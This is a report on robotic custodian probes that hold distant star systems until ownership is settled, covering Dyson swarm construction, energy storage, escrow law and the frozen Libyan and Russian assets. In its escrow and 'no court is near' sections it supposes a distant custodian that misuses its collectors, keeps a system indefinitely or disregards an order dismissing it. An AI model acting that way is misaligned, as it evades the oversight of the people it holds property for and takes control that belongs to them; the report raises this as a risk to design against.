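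### Markers, watchers and factories

A custodian that only has to show it was there first could be a much simpler marker, such as a mirror or an engraved plate. Lacki calculates that the Vera Rubin Observatory's sky survey could detect a mirror of 100 square centimetres as far away as the Sun when it reflected sunlight towards Earth. But the chance of catching any one mirror in a single snapshot of the whole sky is about five in a million. Being visible from every direction around a Sun-like star would take at least 340 mirrors, as far from the star as Earth is from the Sun, and without upkeep they would collide within about a million years. A marker preserves evidence of an early arrival for anyone who looks closely, but it cannot signal to Earth that somebody has come or do anything for the claimants later.

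A watcher adds sensors and a transmitter. *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) traces the idea to the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell, who suggested that advanced civilisations might station AI monitors near younger ones. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) considers both probes that stay active throughout the trip and probes that wake on arrival. A watcher could record who came, when, and what the system looked like beforehand, which would help a later court decide on compensation. It cannot stop the newcomers, and its report from 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to reach Earth. A force sent in response at half the speed of light would arrive 3,000 years after the intrusion.

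A factory seed does all this and also gives the eventual owners an earlier start. Suppose they are chosen T years after the seed's launch. Without a seed in place, they would have to send their own probe at a tenth of light speed, and it would arrive in year T + 10,000. With a seed, they only need to send an order, which arrives in year T + 1,000, and building can begin then or in year 10,000, whichever is later. The seed therefore saves T years or 9,000 years, whichever is less (this report's calculation). If the owners are chosen 200 years after launch, it saves 200 years. Even saving the full 9,000 years would gain them only about a millionth of the light a Sun-like star emits over its lifetime.

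Better engines could eliminate the saving. If the owners can send a probe at half the speed of light in year 200, it arrives in year 2,200, long before the original seed. Sandberg's rule is that waiting for a faster craft is worthwhile whenever the wait is shorter than the travel time saved. On this route, a probe only 10% faster saves about 900 years. Launching early therefore makes most sense once engines have nearly stopped improving.

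### Whether extra payload slows a probe

Custody adds instructions to a probe, and it may add equipment. The instructions would barely slow it down. Suppose two civilisations begin spreading at the same moment, one interested only in speed and the other in filling the places it reaches with good lives. Both need probes with an AI, star charts and a huge technical library. Telling the second civilisation's probes what to do on arrival might increase their data by a billionth. Data are a small part of the mass, so the probes might be slower by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in under four days. The instructions could also be very short, such as an order to obey whatever messages follow, which is most of what a custodian needs.

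Data storage is not an obstacle, because a copy of all the data in the human world would weigh under three grams in DNA. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for that data, and DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram.

Equipment adds more to the launch energy or travel time. If the launch energy stays the same, a probe with 10% more mass is about 5% slower, so the 10,000-year journey takes almost 500 years longer (author's calculation). Using 10% more launch energy would avoid the delay. At higher speeds, the braking rocket makes every addition increase the launch mass far more. A one-kilogram telescope on a fusion probe at 80% of light speed adds about 450 tonnes at launch.

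The comparison between the two civilisations also assumes that the patient one copies its probes as fast as its rival, and turns to other aims only when there is nothing left to claim. Dormant seeds make no copies, so the civilisation has to launch each one from home. If the galaxy is an even disc of 250 billion stars, about 100 million lie within 1,000 light-years. Sending ten four-tonne seeds to each would take about half a minute of the Sun's output, with the losses Armstrong and Sandberg assume, but nearly six million years of humanity's present energy use (author's calculation). A few seeds could go out early, but covering the neighbourhood would have to wait until large collectors surround the Sun, and by then other groups may have collectors too.

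### What presence secures

Several writers treat the first to arrive as the owner in practice, but the probes they describe can do more than wait. Sandberg's model of a race between settlers assumes that nobody can take a claimed system, because the holder could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader worse off. A seed that is not allowed to build anything cannot make that threat. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that a dominant group might station across the universe to stop anyone else from settling it. These probes could also lie dormant for ages, but they would have to be able to stop an intruder.

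Watching alone does not deter much either. Forethought argues that any system that relies on detecting and punishing offences across millions of light-years is bound to fail, because news takes so long to travel and nobody nearby wants to spend resources on punishment. The argument is weaker across 1,000 light-years. An intruder may have left relatives, partners or property near the Sun, and a court there could act against them once the report arrived. That threat would not deter a settler who has cut all ties.

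A seed that broadcasts its position keeps people who want to follow the rules from settling a claimed system by mistake, and nobody can plead ignorance afterwards. But the broadcast also shows hostile arrivals where to find the seed. A silent seed buried under an asteroid's surface warns nobody off, but it might survive an invasion and keep reporting, so the claimants could send one of each.

The factory is the part of a dormant seed most worth stealing. Ellery suggests that an alien probe might leave a universal constructor, a machine able to build almost anything, in exchange for the resources it had used. An intruder who broke the lock on an undefended seed would get much the same thing. The seed could be built to destroy its factory if someone tampers with it, but the claimants would then lose their early start along with the system.

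## Building energy collectors before there are owners

Unlike a dormant seed, a builder unlocks its factory, mines a small planet or some asteroids, makes mirrors or panels from the rock, and uses their power to mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how quickly this could be done at Mercury, because the intergalactic launches they proposed would need much of the Sun's power. If they are roughly right, a custodian could surround a star with collectors in a few decades, probably long before anyone had settled who owned the star.

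### How one square kilometre of panels takes a planet apart

The model has five main inputs:

- Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Refining and losses take the rest.
- Half of the material is fit for making collectors.
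- Turning it into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample because they expect the collectors to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts.

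The feedback is very strong. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. Each kilogram launched from the planet becomes half a kilogram of collector, which covers 0.13 square metres and delivers about 380 watts. Mining and lifting that kilogram takes 90 megajoules, so the collector repays the energy in under three days of operation (the author's own calculation from the model's inputs). The bottleneck is therefore the five years of processing. In its first five years, the starting array lifts about 5 million tonnes, enough for 670 square kilometres of collectors.

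Power rises in five-year steps at first, then gradually settles into smooth exponential growth. Armstrong and Sandberg find that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. They say the details hardly matter as long as the energy collected is used to build more collectors.

A simplified version supports them. It assumes that each day's growth in power equals the power one processing time earlier divided by the 2.7-day payback time, and that lifting never gets cheaper as the planet shrinks. The job then takes about 10 years with one year of processing, 36 with five, and 240 with fifty (author's calculation). In the smooth phase of the five-year version, the swarm doubles every eight or nine months. That pace is not extreme compared with other forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a population of robots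 paying for its own expansion could plausibly double in a matter of months.

### Waste heat and lighter mirrors

The model does not account for waste heat. By the end, a noticeable fraction of the Sun's output is arriving at Mercury, and any energy not carried away as kinetic energy must be radiated. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that Mercury would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate the Sun's whole output. Iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K.

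Limiting Mercury's surface temperature also limits the power available for dismantling it, because the surface must radiate away the waste heat and can do so only in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At 2,000 K, Mercury can radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Pulling the planet apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If lifting produces as much waste heat as useful work, the job takes about 840 years at 2,000 K and about 50 years at 4,000 K (author's calculation, using the article's method). In the original model, only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, so the job could take up to nine times as long at either temperature.

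The article considers several solutions to this. Pumping the heat into the planet would soon fail, because the Sun's full output would warm the whole of Mercury by more than a degree a second. Heavy orbiting scoops might catch rock thrown a few hundred metres up, leaving most of the heat in the scoops. But the easiest solution is to use much less of the planet.

Sandberg has since moved in the same direction. He now prefers very light foil held up by the pressure of sunlight, which would require only the biggest asteroids. He accepts that waste heat may slow concentrated mining, and sees this as another reason to work on many asteroids at once. He is more concerned about scheduling how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment.

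The star determines how light the foil must be. For the Sun, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) gives a figure of 1.53 grams per square metre for a perfect mirror. At that density, covering a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit would take 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, about a five-thousandth of Mercury's mass or 7% of that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Even if half the rock were unusable, Mercury could supply enough in about 200 days without its surface exceeding 2,000 K (author's calculation). These figures exclude the machinery that turns light into power, which could easily outweigh the foil.

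Mining asteroids would take even less energy. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, lists the energy needed to lift a kilogram off each body in the solar system: 63 megajoules for Earth, 9 for Mercury, 3 for the Moon and almost nothing for asteroids. This difference is the strongest practical objection to the Mercury plan, and it also removes most of the reason for destroying a planet.

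### A swarm cannot be left alone

A failed swarm of collectors would change its system far more than a failed dormant seed. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) calculates that if collectors in a full swarm around a Sun-like star lost their steering, a typical one would be hit within about two months if the orbits ran in every direction. Each crash would make hundreds of fast fragments, any of which could wreck another collector, so the destruction would speed up and could be over in days. More orderly orbits would delay the first crash, but the pull of planets like Jupiter and Saturn would make them cross within a few million years at most. Starlight would then blow the finest dust out of the system (Lacki, *Dust to Dust*), and the claimants could never get that material back.

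Sheets of foil held up by sunlight might do better. Gravity and the push of sunlight both weaken with the square of distance, so a single sheet that balances at one distance from the star balances at any distance, and drifts off when nudged. McInnes shows that a dense cloud of sheets can correct this drift, because a sheet that moves outwards has more of the cloud between it and the star, gets less light, and falls back. Light scattered inside the cloud can spoil this effect near the outer edge. Lacki adds that the balance could fail if sheets lost their orientation or became less reflective.

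A custodian that builds collectors around a star commits to maintaining them. Once they catch most of the star's light, some active system has to keep steering and repairing them until ownership is settled, and nobody can make that system dormant again without first dismantling the swarm.

### What to do with the light

Collectors save energy only if someone uses the power or stores it. With no owners there are few legitimate uses, so the case for saving starlight depends on storage. A Sun-like star gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen stores about 13 megajoules per kilogram, so storing one year's light would take 150 Earth masses of water. Antimatter is the densest store that physics allows, but a year's light would still take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of fuel, half of it antimatter (author's calculation, assuming no losses). That is the mass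 of a small asteroid every year, and nobody knows how to build an industry that could produce it. The antimatter would also have to be kept away from ordinary matter until ownership is settled.

A spinning black hole could also store energy and return up to 29% of its mass as energy, but most systems don't have one. Very small black holes would return nearly all their mass as energy as they evaporated, but their size would determine the timing, so owners couldn't choose when the energy was released.

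A planetary system may already hold a large store of energy that doesn't drain over time. Harry estimates that the Sun's giant planets contain enough fusion fuel for 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, which is about four million years of the Sun's total output (the conversion is the author's). Capturing all of the Sun's output for a thousand years and storing it without loss would add only 0.025% to that.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should want the energy early, because computing takes less of it as the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible should secure its raw materials and then sleep. They expect the cooling to continue for about 1.4 trillion years and to allow up to 10³⁰ times as much computation per joule. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving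 Fermi's paradox'* (2019) replies that a civilisation able to compute reversibly, without erasing bits, has no reason to sleep until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and fully exploited it. Both positions treat a shining star as waste. They disagree about whether to be idle in the meantime, but this matters less for a custodian, which has to be fairly idle anyway.

If the aim is to keep fuel for later, slowing the star's fusion makes more sense than storing its light. Removing gas from a star lowers the pressure in its core, which slows fusion. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculate that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres, would lengthen the Sun's normal hydrogen-burning life from 10 billion years to 16 or 20 billion. The longer figure applies if the gas stays in a close orbit, where lifting it takes only 0.03%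 of the Sun's output. Blowing it away as a wind takes about 3%. At ten times the removal rate, using up to a third of the Sun's output, they think the Sun could become a red dwarf that lasts for trillions of years, and perhaps 50 trillion if engineers fed the stored gas back in. They call capturing the energy and storing the gas "massive hurdles".

Harry's newer simulation suggests that removing the Sun's gas slowly would extend its life much less. Even with gas removed two and a half times as fast as Scoggins and Kipping's basic rate, hydrogen burning ends only 0.4 billion years later than it otherwise would. The most likely reason for the gap is that Scoggins and Kipping pieced the Sun's future together from models of ordinary lighter stars, while Harry followed a single star throughout. Scoggins and Kipping warn that their method ignores the spent fuel in the core of a star that has lost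 its outer layers.

Neither result helps a custodian much. Removing gas for a thousand years, even at the faster rate of 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms a year, would take away only one ten-millionth of the Sun's mass. A Sun-like star's brightness varies with roughly the fourth power of its mass, so the star would end the millennium dimmer by four parts in ten million. The total saving would be about two hours of sunlight (author's calculation, which overstates the saving by assuming the star dims at once). Removing gas is better left to the eventual owners, who would have billions of years ahead of them and would lose almost nothing by starting a thousand years late.

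The remaining reason to build the collectors early is that the owners would have full power as soon as they are chosen, without waiting for construction.

### What building takes away from the claimants

Dismantling a planet is irreversible. Reassembling Mercury would release the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules that it took to separate its parts, about 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, enough to heat the rock by roughly 11,000 degrees (author's calculation). The result would be a ball of melt and vapour with Mercury's mass. Any evidence in its original crust about the system's past would be lost unless someone had surveyed the planet properly first.

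Some claimants may object to much less than that. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes keeping seven-eighths of the Solar System as wilderness, with limited human impact and no use as a resource. The fraction applies to the Solar System as a whole rather than to each object, so a custodian could comply by mining a few bodies and leaving the others alone. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a stricter conservationist view, in which people have duties towards celestial bodies themselves and should leave them as intact as possible, ideally shielded from robots as well as astronauts. Someone with this view would object even to a dormant seed, and would certainly reject a builder.

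An exponential builder is also hard to stop once it has used an eighth of a planet. In the simplified Mercury model, it uses the rest in about two years (author's calculation). If someone 1,000 light-years away sent an order to stop as soon as they learned that the first eighth was gone, the order would arrive two thousand years too late. The limit therefore has to be in the standing orders before construction starts.

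Claimants who are happy to see planets mined may still want something other than energy collectors built. A full swarm close to the star would block visible sunlight from the outer planets, which would ruin them for anyone who hoped to plant forests there. People who want living space need habitats, and those who want computation may prefer cold machinery far from the star.

The most ambitious plans for arriving probes treat Dyson swarms as a first step. The probes would strip gas from stars and feed it to rapidly spinning black holes, which could in theory turn up to 42% of the mass that falls in into energy. Some galaxies would keep the energy for their own civilisations, while others would beam it home. Beaming requires enormous transmitters, and the civilisation that sent the probes needs receivers in the right place perhaps billions of years later. The nearer the galaxy is to the limit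 of contact, the more the expansion of the universe weakens the beam, so any delay reduces the energy that arrives. A custodian without owners can't know which use to prepare for, and if it guesses, it makes one of the largest decisions that should have been left to the claimants.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that it could be rational for a civilisation to leave room for other views about what matters, especially where that is easy, because it may be unsure of its own values and cannot easily renegotiate a plan of expansion once probes have left. This reason for restraint doesn't depend on liking wilderness. Leaving a planet alone when asteroids would do seems to be one of the easiest ways to leave that room. Even the reply to their paper, which favours exploiting everything, includes the hope that somebody would keep a few stars as public art.

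### A full swarm, a pilot plant or a stockpile

A custodian could do part of the work of building energy collectors before ownership is settled. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm built from Mars that stops growing once it can supply as much power as Earth used in 2019. A custodian's pilot plant could likewise stop growing at a fixed size. The custodian could also fill warehouses with folded foil and leave it there. Harry suggests something similar for a giant sunshade, with folded spares kept on the Moon until someone needs them.

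The table compares these options with a dormant seed for a system like ours. The pilot plant has used a billionth of Mercury's mass, about as much as a rock 6 kilometres across. All the figures are the author's own, calculated from the simplified Mercury model and the foil weight above.

| What the custodian builds | Material mined | Power during the wait | Mining left when owners are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
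| Nothing (dormant seed) | Repairs only | Almost none | 36 years |
| Pilot plant | A billionth of Mercury | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts | 21 years |
| Pilot plant and a full stock of foil | About 14% of Ceres | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts | None |
| Full swarm of heavy collectors | All of Mercury | 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts | None |

In every row except the last, the owners also have to wait up to five years for the final parts to reach their orbits.

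The late doublings use nearly all the rock but take very little time. A pilot plant needs only the early doublings, so it gives the owners 15 years of the 36-year head start while doing a billionth of the damage. It also lets the custodian test its mining and refining on local rock and discover bad assumptions before anyone depends on the result.

The plant could also power a laser to slow the owners' ships as they arrive, replacing heavy braking rockets. If half the plant's power went into the beam, light reflecting off a 100,000-tonne ship would slow it at about 4 metres per second squared, and could stop it from a tenth of light speed in under three months (author's calculation). The beam would also be a formidable weapon, since even this "small" plant would produce about 6,000 times as much power as humanity uses.

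A stockpile of collector foil would let the eventual owners build a full swarm sooner, but it would take a long time to make. With the pilot plant's power, and at the Mercury model's 90 megajoules per kilogram, mining and making enough foil for a full swarm would take about 2,900 years, so a thousand-year wait would produce about a third of it. Folded foil stored on an asteroid needs no steering, blocks no light and can't start a chain of collisions. Claimants who dislike the plan can refuse to unfold it, though the asteroid it came from is still used up. However, whoever controls the stockpile could go from running a modest plant to capturing the whole output of a star in a few years, and the claimants would have to trust the custodian not to do this.

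### How much is saved energy and how much is readiness

At one-third efficiency, a full swarm that runs for a thousand years before anyone owns it delivers the equivalent of about 330 years of the star's total output. Having the swarm ready is a 36-year head start, worth 12 years of output at the same efficiency. If the custodian could store all the energy collected during the wait, that energy would be worth about 28 times as much as the head start and would account for about 97% of the total gain. For a wait of a century, its share would be just under three-quarters (author's calculation).

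Those shares assume perfect storage. Over a thousand years, readiness would be the larger part of the gain if storage returned less than 3.6% of the energy put in, and it would be the whole gain if there were no storage. Having no storage is the more realistic case for now, because nobody has a plausible way to store even one year of a star's light. That could change if somebody learned to make antimatter in bulk, and the custodian could leave that question to the owners as well.

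Having collectors ready before ownership is settled gains very little by itself. Starting 36 years sooner saves only 3.6 parts in a billion of a Sun-like star's lifetime light. That would justify accepting a risk of less than one in 250 million that the custodian never hands the system over, compared with one in ten million for perfectly saving a thousand years of light. The gain is even smaller with foil collectors. If the converting machinery weighs little, the simplified model finishes its mining in about 12 years from a standing start, so a dormant seed would be nearly as good as a finished swarm. The difference would matter little to claimants on Earth, whose order to begin takes a thousand years to arrive.

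## Holding what has been built in escrow

A custodian with a pilot plant or a stockpile of foil holds something valuable for people who do not own it yet. Lawyers have dealt with such arrangements for two thousand years. Their rules would be a good start for a probe's standing orders, but nearly all of them depend on a court that can dismiss the holder.

### The parties and the release condition

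In a typical escrow, someone buying a company pays the price to a bank instead of to the seller. The buyer is the depositor, the seller is the beneficiary and the bank is the escrow agent. A written agreement specifies the event that releases the money, such as a regulator's approval of the sale. Until then neither side can take the money alone, and the agent may do only what the agreement permits.

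A careful agreement also sets a last date, after which the agent returns the money to the depositor if the event hasn't happened. If the two sides disagree about whether it has, the agent can pay the money into court, where they can argue their case.

Nobody owned the star system before the probe arrived, so there is no depositor to return it to. Custody therefore needs some other default if no settlement is reached, and every default gives somebody a reason to stall. If held systems open to all comers after a thousand years, whoever has the fastest ships gains by blocking a settlement until then. If everyone gets an equal share instead, those who expect less than that from negotiation will stall. An equal split seems safer, since it gives the weaker parties some leverage, although somebody would still have to decide how to count copies and offspring. With no default, the custodian keeps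 the system indefinitely, which benefits whoever controls the custodian.

The probe also has to be able to detect when the condition has been met. Silence from Earth could mean that people are still negotiating, have stopped transmitting or are dead, and a distant probe could not get a timely answer. The release condition should therefore be a message that the probe can authenticate, and the default should depend on a date, so that the probe never has to infer what has happened on Earth.

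### Sequesters, receivers and trustees

In Roman law, two people who both claimed a thing could hand it to a third, the sequester, who kept it and gave it to whoever won the dispute. Someone looking after a friend's goods did not legally possess them, but a sequester did. The jurist Florentinus explains in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, that this stopped the waiting time from counting towards either rival's possession. Otherwise it could have helped one of them become the owner, since a Roman could gain ownership of a thing by holding it in good faith for long enough. A custody agreement needs the same rule. However many centuries a probe spends in a system, that time should not count towards ownership for the custodian, for whoever launched the probe or for any claimant.

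Modern courts often appoint a receiver when the disputed property is a business or a building that somebody has to run. The appointment does not transfer title. The receiver is an officer of the court and owes no special duty to the party who asked for the appointment. The court's order sets the receiver's powers. The receiver files accounts, usually needs permission for major sales, and takes a fee out of the property.

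A trustee has wider duties, including preserving the property, making it productive and treating the beneficiaries impartially. A trustee also may not profit from the position. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, although the child could not have obtained it. Under the same rule, a custodian could not claim the next star for itself, even if nobody else wanted it.

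A dormant seed is much like a sequester, while a builder is closer to a trustee. A trustee's duty to make property productive works well for money, because a beneficiary who receives £110 instead of £100 has no complaint, but a claimant who receives mirrors instead of a planet might have one. English and American land law has an older rule for such cases. Someone who holds land for life, before it passes to someone else, may generally keep working mines that are already open but may not open new ones without permission. A newly discovered star system has no open mines, so under this rule a builder would need the claimants' permission before digging at all.

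### Libya's frozen fund

In 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the UN Security Council froze the foreign assets of the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. It said it intended to make them available later for the benefit of the Libyan people. Fifteen years later, it has not done so, largely because Libyans have not agreed on who governs them. The government in Tripoli faces rival authorities in the east, and the split deepened after the elections planned for December 2021 were postponed indefinitely (allAfrica, *Libya's Political Process Regains Momentum, but Window for Action Is Narrowing*, 2026). In September 2026 the two camps agreed to hold a vote within two years (allAfrica, *UN Hails Libya Election Deal*, 2026).

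The freeze protected the fund from looting but stopped its managers from doing their job. They needed the UN's permission even to move cash out of accounts that charged negative interest. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that the fund missed about $4.1 billion in equity returns. Cash that earned nothing from 2011 to early 2025 would have lost almost 30% of its purchasing power (the author's calculation from American consumer prices).

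Resolution 2769, which the Security Council adopted on 16 January 2025, relaxed this a little by letting the authority place frozen cash in low-risk time deposits and fixed-income investments, provided the money and its earnings stayed frozen. The Council had taken nearly 14 years to grant a power that an ordinary trustee has from the start. Alwasat (2026) reported that the authority's financial assets, including cash, stood at $51.8 billion by the first quarter of 2026, up 1.7% from the end of 2025.

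Oversight was slow too. In 2018 a UN panel of experts criticised Belgium for letting interest and dividends on frozen Libyan assets be paid out, because Belgian officials had read the sanctions as covering the capital but not the income from it. The freeze's drafters had not settled who would get that income. Africa Intelligence's *UN appoints audit firm to review frozen Libyan funds* (2026) reported in June that the Security Council was about to choose a firm to audit all the banks holding the money.

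One part of the estate, the fund's lawsuits against Goldman Sachs and Société Générale, did better. In 2015, while two men each claimed to be the fund's chairman, the High Court in London appointed receivers to run the lawsuits, so they could pursue the money before anyone decided who was in charge of the fund. The fund lost to Goldman, but Société Générale settled in 2017 for €963 million.

### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

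On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned transactions with the reserves of Russia's central bank. Most of the reserves in Europe were at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear normally passes on the cash from interest and maturing bonds by the end of the day, and the customer earns nothing on it in the meantime. Because it could not pass on the cash from Russia's bonds, Euroclear invested it.

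Interfax's *Euroclear's income from frozen Russian assets down 23% in Q1* (2026) gives the interest as €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025. It has since fallen with interest rates. Kommersant (2026) put the year's total so far at €3.6 billion on 30 October, 6% less than in the same period of 2025.

The Council of the EU decided in *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/576* (2024) that neither the owner nor the holder should get this windfall. The bonds' own payments stay blocked with the rest of the reserves. The Council reasoned that the profit from reinvesting those payments need not go to Russia, even after the freeze ends, because customers had no right to interest on such cash. It also reasoned that Euroclear could not expect to benefit from an unintended effect of the sanctions. The Council told Euroclear to keep separate accounts and pay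 no dividends from the profit, and later directed most of the money to Ukraine.

The first-quarter 2026 figures in Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* show how this works in practice. The percentages and the last row are the author's own calculations.

| Where the income went, first quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU, to support Ukraine | €744 million | 66% |
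| Belgium, in tax | €270 million | 24% |
| Euroclear, set aside | €65 million | 6% |
| Remainder, probably costs | About €50 million | 4% |

The EU contribution covers only profits earned since 15 February 2024. It had reached €8 billion by August 2026, according to *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That is about two-fifths of the interest Euroclear earned from 2022 to June 2026 (author's calculation).

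The use of the money has changed. European Pravda's *EU to allocate €1.5 billion in proceeds from frozen Russian assets* (2025) reports that 90% of the first two payments bought military aid. Since the third, 95% has gone towards repaying loans to Ukraine, including €45 billion that the G7 countries lent in expectation of this income. At the latest rate of €1.4 billion every six months, that share would repay the €45 billion in about 17 years, ignoring interest (author's calculation). The lenders therefore have a strong reason to want the assets to stay frozen, whatever happens to the original dispute.

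The release terms have changed too. Until December 2025, all 27 member states had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so a single veto could have sent the assets back to Russia, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The Council then replaced this with an emergency regulation, adopted by majority vote. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) describes a freeze that can last as long as economic risks persist. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the Council exceeded its powers by using an economic clause for what is mainly foreign policy. Whether or not that is right, the Council can both extend the wait and decide who receives the income in the meantime, two powers that an escrow lawyer would try hard to keep separate.

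The capital itself is still in dispute. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets, which would have tapped the assets themselves for the first time (Centre for European Reform, *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*). Belgium objected to the legal and financial risk, and EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. The idea returned in September 2026, when Euronews published *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* On 19 November Euroclear, by then holding €204 billion, told the European Parliament that the latest suggestions were still unworkable (Powers, 2026, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*).

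Russia's central bank has challenged the indefinite asset freeze in the EU's General Court. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* describes another case, against a regulation that reserves the EU's right to use the assets to service Ukraine's debt. The bank also sued Euroclear in Moscow for about $232 billion, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The Moscow court ruled for the bank on 15 May 2026, and Euroclear lost its appeal on 16 July. Euroclear says in *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) that it does not recognise the court's jurisdiction.

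### Who pays, who benefits and who loses

A custodian of energy collectors would raise the same questions about money, but some of the usual answers would fail at that scale. Receivers and trustees recover their proper expenses from the property, and whoever launches a probe could reasonably ask for the same. Without interest, the debt would be small, since the one-tonne seed described earlier carries about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ joules at launch, which its pilot plant could generate in 14 seconds. At 3% interest a year, however, the sender's refund would exceed the lifetime output of a Sun-like star after about 2,000 years, when the seed was only a fifth of the way to its destination (author's calculation). The agreement should fix the refund as an amount of energy and rule out compound interest.

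Output during the wait is harder to handle. Libya's claimants lost returns because nobody could invest their money. Russia's central bank's money was invested, but the bank got none of the profit. On Earth, a third party could use that profit, but power from a distant star is mostly useful there, where only the custodian can use it. Earth could ask for discoveries or observations, which can be sent by radio, but whoever received them would then have a reason to prolong custody, as Ukraine's lenders do. It is safer to collect only enough power for upkeep and an agreed reserve. The claimants would give up very little, since nobody can store much of the surplus anyway.

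Building might also give the builder a claim. Roman jurists argued over who owned a new thing that one person had made from another's material. Under Justinian's compromise, the owner of the material kept the thing if it could be turned back into raw material, as with a silver cup, but otherwise it belonged to the maker, as with wine from another man's grapes. By that test, a custodian that takes a planet apart has a better claim than one that merely lands on it. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty also preserves ownership of space objects, including those "constructed on a celestial body", and a launching state could argue that this covers mirrors its probe made from local rock. The custody agreement should entitle builders to reimbursement for their work but never to ownership of what they build.

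Somebody also has to bear the losses. Euroclear had €455 million in sanctions-related operating expenses in 2025, including a €342 million provision against future risks, according to its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026). It keeps its remaining profit from the Russian assets as a buffer. A probe has no assets of its own, so if its collectors collide and destroy one another, suing it would recover nothing. The claimants could protect one another by owning shares in all the held systems together until the final division. If 1% of the systems failed, each claimant would then lose 1% of their holding, instead of a few losing everything.

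### When no court is near

A judge who distrusts a receiver can appoint another within days and send officers to change the locks, but this power has always depended on where the property is. In *Booth v. Clark* (1854), the US Supreme Court held that a receiver has no authority outside the appointing court's territory. On a larger scale, Russia's central bank has a judgment against Euroclear, but Euroclear's headquarters and most of its staff are in Belgium, where officials will not enforce it.

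Around a distant star, the custodian controls the only force available. If a custodian 1,000 light-years away misused its collectors, an order dismissing it would work only if it obeyed. A replacement sent at a tenth of light speed would arrive 11,000 years after the offence (author's calculation), and would then have to remove a custodian that had been collecting starlight the whole time. Several holders could share physical control so that none could keep the system alone, but somebody would have to arrange that before launch.

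Changing the terms is a problem even if the custodian is honest. The Council replaced the rules of the freeze on Russian assets after nearly four years, and Euroclear complied. If a probe accepts new terms from Earth, whoever controls the transmitter can control the probe, but bad original terms can't be corrected if it refuses them.

The property also differs. Euroclear holds mostly promises, so if someone stole its records, the governments and banks that owe the money could refuse to pay the thief, but energy collectors would keep supplying power to whoever controlled them.

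## Whether a settled star system can be defended

A rival might therefore prefer seizing a finished swarm to building its own. How easily it could do so depends on whether space warfare is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If it is, an early custodian can keep a star safe until people settle who owns it, but otherwise any strong enough rival that wants the system can take it.

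### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an argument for defence dominance, which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold in a 2026 video. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies about 2.5 million light-years apart, the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each belongs to a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Nobody can travel faster than light. The attacker can choose between lasers, projectiles travelling near the speed of light, and invasion ships.

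A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. If collectors all over a galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target. Wiblin puts the energy needed to blow Earth apart at 10³² joules and concludes that the beam would destroy it in "a few microseconds". His figures actually give a millisecond, but Earth would be destroyed either way.

Distance makes it hard for an attacker to hit a target that can change course. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after such a delay, but a spacecraft that changed its speed by one metre per second could, five million years later, be about a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position (author's calculation).

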